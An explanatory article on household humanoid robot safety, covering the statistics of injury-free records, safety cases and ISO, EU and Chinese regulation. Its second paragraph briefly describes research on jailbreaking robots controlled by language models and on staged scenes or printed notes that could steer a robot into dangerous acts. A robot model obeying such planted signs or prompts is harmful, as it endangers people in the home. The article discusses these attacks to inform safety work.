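Children will also give the robot orders. A four-year-old may ask it for scissors or a lift up to the window, or climb on its back. Adults can give dangerous instructions without realising it, such as telling the robot to clean the bathroom with bleach and an acidic limescale remover, which together produce chlorine gas. Always obeying is unsafe in these cases, but if the robot refuses often, its irritated owner may look for a way around the refusals.

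Some people will deliberately try to make a household robot behave unsafely. *Embodied AI* (Perlo et al., 2025), a survey of risks and policy, describes research in which robots controlled by language models proved vulnerable to "jailbreaking", meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. If a model also acts on what it sees, an attacker might get it to do something dangerous by arranging a scene or writing a sign. In a home, a printed note on a parcel could be enough.

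Researchers have paid less attention to such harms than to collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity, standards or social effects. This is understandable, since researchers can measure a blow much more easily than a misunderstanding. For now the most reliable protection is to restrict what the robot may do. 1X keeps NEO away from hot and sharp things, for example, but this also rules out cooking, one of the chores people would most like to hand over.

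### How many years without an injury

Once a company has dealt with these hazards as well as it can, the obvious way to prove that its robot is safe is to build up a long record in which nobody gets hurt. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND calculated how long such a record would have to be for driverless cars.

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car has a death rate of *λ* per mile, it will cover *n* miles without a death with probability e^(−*λn*). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, *n* has to be so large that a car with the human rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. That requires

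*λn* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3,

which gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Waymo has now driven almost that far, though its cars have been in fatal crashes, so it would need a longer record to pass.

The same rule applies to a home robot. To show that it causes fewer than one serious injury per 10,000 robot-years, a company needs about 30,000 robot-years without a serious injury. That is three years' use of 10,000 robots, the number of NEOs that 1X planned to build in its first year of production. A company could feasibly get that much experience, but only by putting thousands of robots into homes before it knows whether they are safe.

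A robot that is safer than the target could also fail the test by chance. If the true rate were one serious injury per 100,000 robot-years, a tenth of the target, there would be a 26 per cent chance of at least one injury in 30,000 robot-years. After one injury, the company would need about 47,000 robot-years in total to make the same claim, and after two, about 63,000.

Short trials reveal almost nothing about the risk of serious injury. Figure's robot attempted 420 chores in thirty homes. Even if nobody was hurt, the rule of three shows only, with 95% confidence, that the robot seriously injures someone in fewer than one chore in 140. At three chores a day, that is consistent with an injury about every seven weeks. The real rate is surely much lower, but that belief rests on what engineers know about the robot rather than on the length of the trial.

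Nor would 30,000 clean robot-years always mean what they seem to:

- A robot that stands in a cupboard all year adds a robot-year but no risk, so hours of work near people would be a better unit.
- If remote workers step in at difficult moments, the record measures the robot and the workers together, and may get worse when the company withdraws them.
- Early buyers may have fewer toddlers and tidier homes than later ones.
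- If customers report only half of the injuries, the company needs 60,000 robot-years without a report.

Software updates also make it harder to show that a robot is safe. Cars have the same problem, but it is larger for home robots. If a robot that has folded towels for years learns to cook, it hasn't been tested on the hazards of cooking.

The target may be too lenient. At one serious injury per 10,000 robot-years, a million robots would seriously injure 100 people a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the robots replace.

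### Why homes have no benchmark or register

The human benchmark for driving exists because police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. Only part of this data exists for homes. A sample of American emergency departments records which products were involved in injuries such as cuts and burns, but nobody measures how many hours people spend chopping vegetables or carrying laundry downstairs.

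Researchers could make a rough benchmark by combining hospital records with surveys of how people spend their time, but it would still be a poor match for what a home robot does. A driverless taxi does roughly the same job as a human driver on the same streets, whereas a home robot does some chores that its owner used to do and others that nobody bothered with. The robot also changes who bears the risk, because people who cook may burn their own hands, but a robot that cooks may burn a child who is only in the room. For an older person who often falls while cleaning, though, even a fairly clumsy robot might reduce the danger.

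Home robots also have no equivalent of the federal crash reports for driverless cars. No authority makes the companies that sell them report every injury and near miss in a standard form, along with the hours their robots have worked. Companies that sell consumer products in America or Europe do generally have to tell the authorities about serious hazards, so a death would probably not stay secret. Reporting is weaker than for driverless cars partly because road regulators already collected crash data before those cars arrived, and partly because few people would think to report a robot that put a hot pan within a toddler's reach if no one was hurt.

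A register would have to protect privacy, since a full account of an accident might include video of someone's bedroom. For most purposes, an entry would need only a short description, the software version, and whether a person was controlling the robot. Investigators could keep the video.

### What driving can teach

If companies can't wait for 30,000 robot-years, they need another way to argue that a robot is safe. Koopman, who criticises the use of averages for driverless cars, wrote *Embodied AI Safety* (2025) about machines that use AI to act in the physical world. In a podcast interview about the book, Embedded's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, he says that robotaxis have supplied concrete examples of what can go wrong, and that readers should apply each one to what they are building. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) likewise calls road transport a proving ground for machines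 used elsewhere, including in homes.

In Koopman's method, engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful each event is, and put the most effort into reducing the largest risks. This is different from removing bugs. Koopman mentions rental scooters that braked hard at speed and threw their riders off. That could happen even if every line of code did what its programmers intended, because the requirements might have omitted a rule against stopping suddenly while moving. Similarly, a home robot told to put away everything on the bedside table could put away an inhaler that someone needs at night.

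He also warns about common causes, where a single event disables several backups that look independent. On the DC-10 airliner, all three hydraulic lines ran together. When a cargo door came open in flight, the floor collapsed and cut all three. In a kitchen, steam from one pan could fog every camera on a robot at once.

An instruction to supervise a household robot at all times should count for very little as a safety measure, because people who have watched a machine work reliably are not ready to step in when it fails. Someone who has seen a car stop correctly at a thousand red lights is not ready when it drives through one, and an owner who has watched a robot load the dishwasher for a year won't be ready when it drops a knife. Koopman says that a company that relies on such a person is using them as a "moral crumple zone" to absorb the blame for a defective machine. Constant supervision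 would also defeat the purpose of buying the robot.

In *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026), Koopman extends this to humanoids and complains that many AI developers wrongly think testing produces safety. He wants them to understand safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning, how people interact with computers, and legal liability. On the podcast he says that 99 per cent is a great result for machine learning but that life-critical systems need about six more nines, or one failure in a hundred million. A robot doing three chores a day would take about 90,000 years to do a hundred million chores. Most failed chores harm nobody, so the standard should apply only to dangerous failures, but nobody has yet come close to showing that a home robot meets it.

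Lessons from driverless cars can carry over to household robots in this way, but the cars' safety record can't show that a household robot is safe. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) ties every safety case to a specific use in a specific setting. The miles Waymo's cars have driven are evidence about how safe those cars are on the kinds of street where they drive. Those miles would be almost no evidence about whether a robot will drop a kettle, even if Waymo had built the robot.

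### How a safety case would work

A safety case begins with a claim narrow enough to test. For example, a company might claim that its wheeled robot is acceptably safe for tidying toys and folding towels in single-storey homes, including homes with toddlers. The company breaks this into smaller claims, usually one for each hazard, and gives evidence for each. It also states its assumptions, for instance that the owner hasn't attached anything heavy to the robot's arms. The company has to keep checking these assumptions after the robot goes on sale, because the safety case fails if an important one turns out to be false.

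For a walking robot, one of the smaller claims would be about falls:

serious injuries per year = falls per year × chance that someone is in the way × chance that the fall seriously injures them.

| Design (illustrative) | Falls per year | Someone in the way | Serious injury if hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 2% | 5% | One per 100 robot-years |
| Improved | 1 | 0.4% | 2.5% | One per 10,000 robot-years |

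The improved robot balances better, keeps further from people when it walks, and has more padding. Together, these modest changes reduce the risk a hundredfold.

The company can also test each part much faster than it could count injuries. A hundred robots would produce about a hundred falls in a year even at the lower rate, and a laboratory can drop the robot onto child-sized crash dummies as many times as needed. The main advantage of a safety case over a simple record is that the company can gather most of the evidence before the robot enters anyone's home.

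However, the multiplication is valid only if the percentages describe actual falls. If the company measures how often people are near the robot on an ordinary afternoon, it will probably underestimate the risk, because a robot is most likely to fall when a child pulls its arm or a dog runs between its legs. If someone is in the way in 20 per cent of falls instead of 0.4 per cent, the improved robot causes a serious injury every 200 robot-years. The company should therefore look at who was nearby in actual falls, including those that hurt nobody.

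Koopman also asks who makes sure that nobody misuses or abuses the machine, and who deals with the situation when it leaves the environment it was designed for. Both questions are especially hard to answer in a home. A taxi company can keep its cars within a mapped area and inspect them every night, but a household robot's maker may not know that a family has bought a trampoline, adopted a puppy or invited six children to a party.

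A safety case can also be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people aboard died. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe anyway. A robot company under pressure to start selling would be at least as tempted to argue for the conclusion it wanted. It therefore needs an independent assessor who sees the evidence on both sides and can reject the argument. Once the robots are in use, the company should check the argument's predictions against its records. If it predicted one fall per robot-year and customers report five, it should stop the robots from walking around people until it knows why.

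Koopman also thinks that carmakers' usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, is too weak. He compares levels of safety to poison, something non-toxic and something edible. In this analogy, a robot that is just safe enough to avoid a recall is non-toxic but not edible.

### What the rules cover

The main international standard for home robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition dates from 2014. According to ISO, a new edition for personal and commercial service robots was awaiting final approval in June 2026. It deals with physical contact between people and robots, which a standard for home robots needs to cover.

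A separate standard for robots that must actively balance, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft at that time. ISO defines these as robots that could become unstable without power. The draft covers only industrial sites that bar or restrict public access, and it excludes household robots. Novanta, a supplier that is helping to write the standard, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so the standard should be finished around mid-2028.

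The standard written specifically for robots that can fall over will not cover the robots most likely to fall on a child. ISO refers the makers of those robots to ISO 13482 instead. However, IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, warns that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. Neither ISO 13482 nor the standard for robots that can fall over can be as precise as the one for robot mowers.

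The main new law in Europe is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Makers must first eliminate or reduce hazards through design, then add protection against those that remain, and only then warn users about the rest. They must also allow for misuse resulting from "readily predictable human behaviour", which should include a child climbing on a robot. The regulation doesn't use a human benchmark.

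Several of its requirements address problems that arise with a robot that has arms and legs. A power failure must not create a hazard or make the robot drop what it is holding. The robot must be stable enough not to fall over. An emergency stop must not create new risks, but it may trigger protective movements where necessary, so a humanoid could presumably crouch before it switches off.

Other requirements are harder to reconcile with a general-purpose robot. A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space". That limit is clear for a machine that stacks boxes, but much less clear for a robot whose main attraction is that its owner can ask for something new. A strict reading would favour robots with a fixed list of chores, which the maker could extend as it produced evidence for each new one.

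The regulation also may not cover home robots at all. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they already fall under European rules on electrical or radio equipment, and almost any robot with Wi-Fi counts as radio equipment. The regulation doesn't define a household appliance. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly one, but a humanoid that folds clothes and helps someone out of the bath is much harder to classify. If it counted as an appliance, it would be exempt from the rules on falling over when sold to families but not when sold to factories, which would make little sense.

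An excluded robot would still have to comply with other laws. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) lists the general product safety rules in force since December 2024, a revised directive on liability for defective products that applies from December 2026, and the coming Cyber Resilience Act. These laws cover many of the same dangers, but in much more general terms.

The EU changed its AI rules for machines in July 2026. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace-safety rules, machinery makers should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act, because the Machinery Regulation will include the AI requirements instead. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the AI Act's definition of a "safety component". The definition now covers an AI system only if its provider intends it to prevent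 or reduce risks, and excludes systems meant solely for assistance, automation or convenience. A system that detects toddlers would qualify, while one that selects which pills to fetch might not, even though a mistake by either could kill someone.

Perlo and colleagues, who examined American, British and European rules before these changes, identify three main gaps in safety. First, there is no adequate process for certifying robots that can go into homes, and it isn't clear which regulator should run one. They think it is unrealistic to expect laboratories that now test materials and locks to judge a machine that makes its own decisions. Second, few good tests of such machines exist, and no law requires companies to use them. Third, the rules for monitoring robots after sale are vague.

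They exaggerate one problem with monitoring by calling two data-retention rules contradictory. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to keep certain safety data for a year and the AI Act requires at least six months, so a company that keeps the data for a year satisfies both. The more serious weakness is that the Machinery Regulation requires these records only so that a company can prove compliance when an authority asks. The records would help to investigate an accident, but they would not give the public an injury rate.

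Perlo and colleagues want governments to make robots pass safety tests before the public can use them. This would be stricter than the usual rules for household products, but California's permits for driverless cars are a precedent. They let the state start with small trials and withdraw permission when something goes wrong. Regulators could similarly allow a robot into a few hundred volunteers' homes to do a short list of chores, then allow more homes and more chores as the evidence improved. This would slow companies down, though probably less than a serious accident would, judging by what happened to Cruise.

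China, which Perlo and colleagues leave out, may produce detailed rules sooner. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write at least 100 standards by 2028, including some on capability tests and safety. On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. Xinhua reports that another, on ethics, would make robots protect privacy automatically in intimate settings and ask for confirmation before close physical contact. It would also give every humanoid a unique code that nobody can alter. If the authorities also required companies to report injuries and hours of work under that code, China would have the beginnings of the register that home robots lack.
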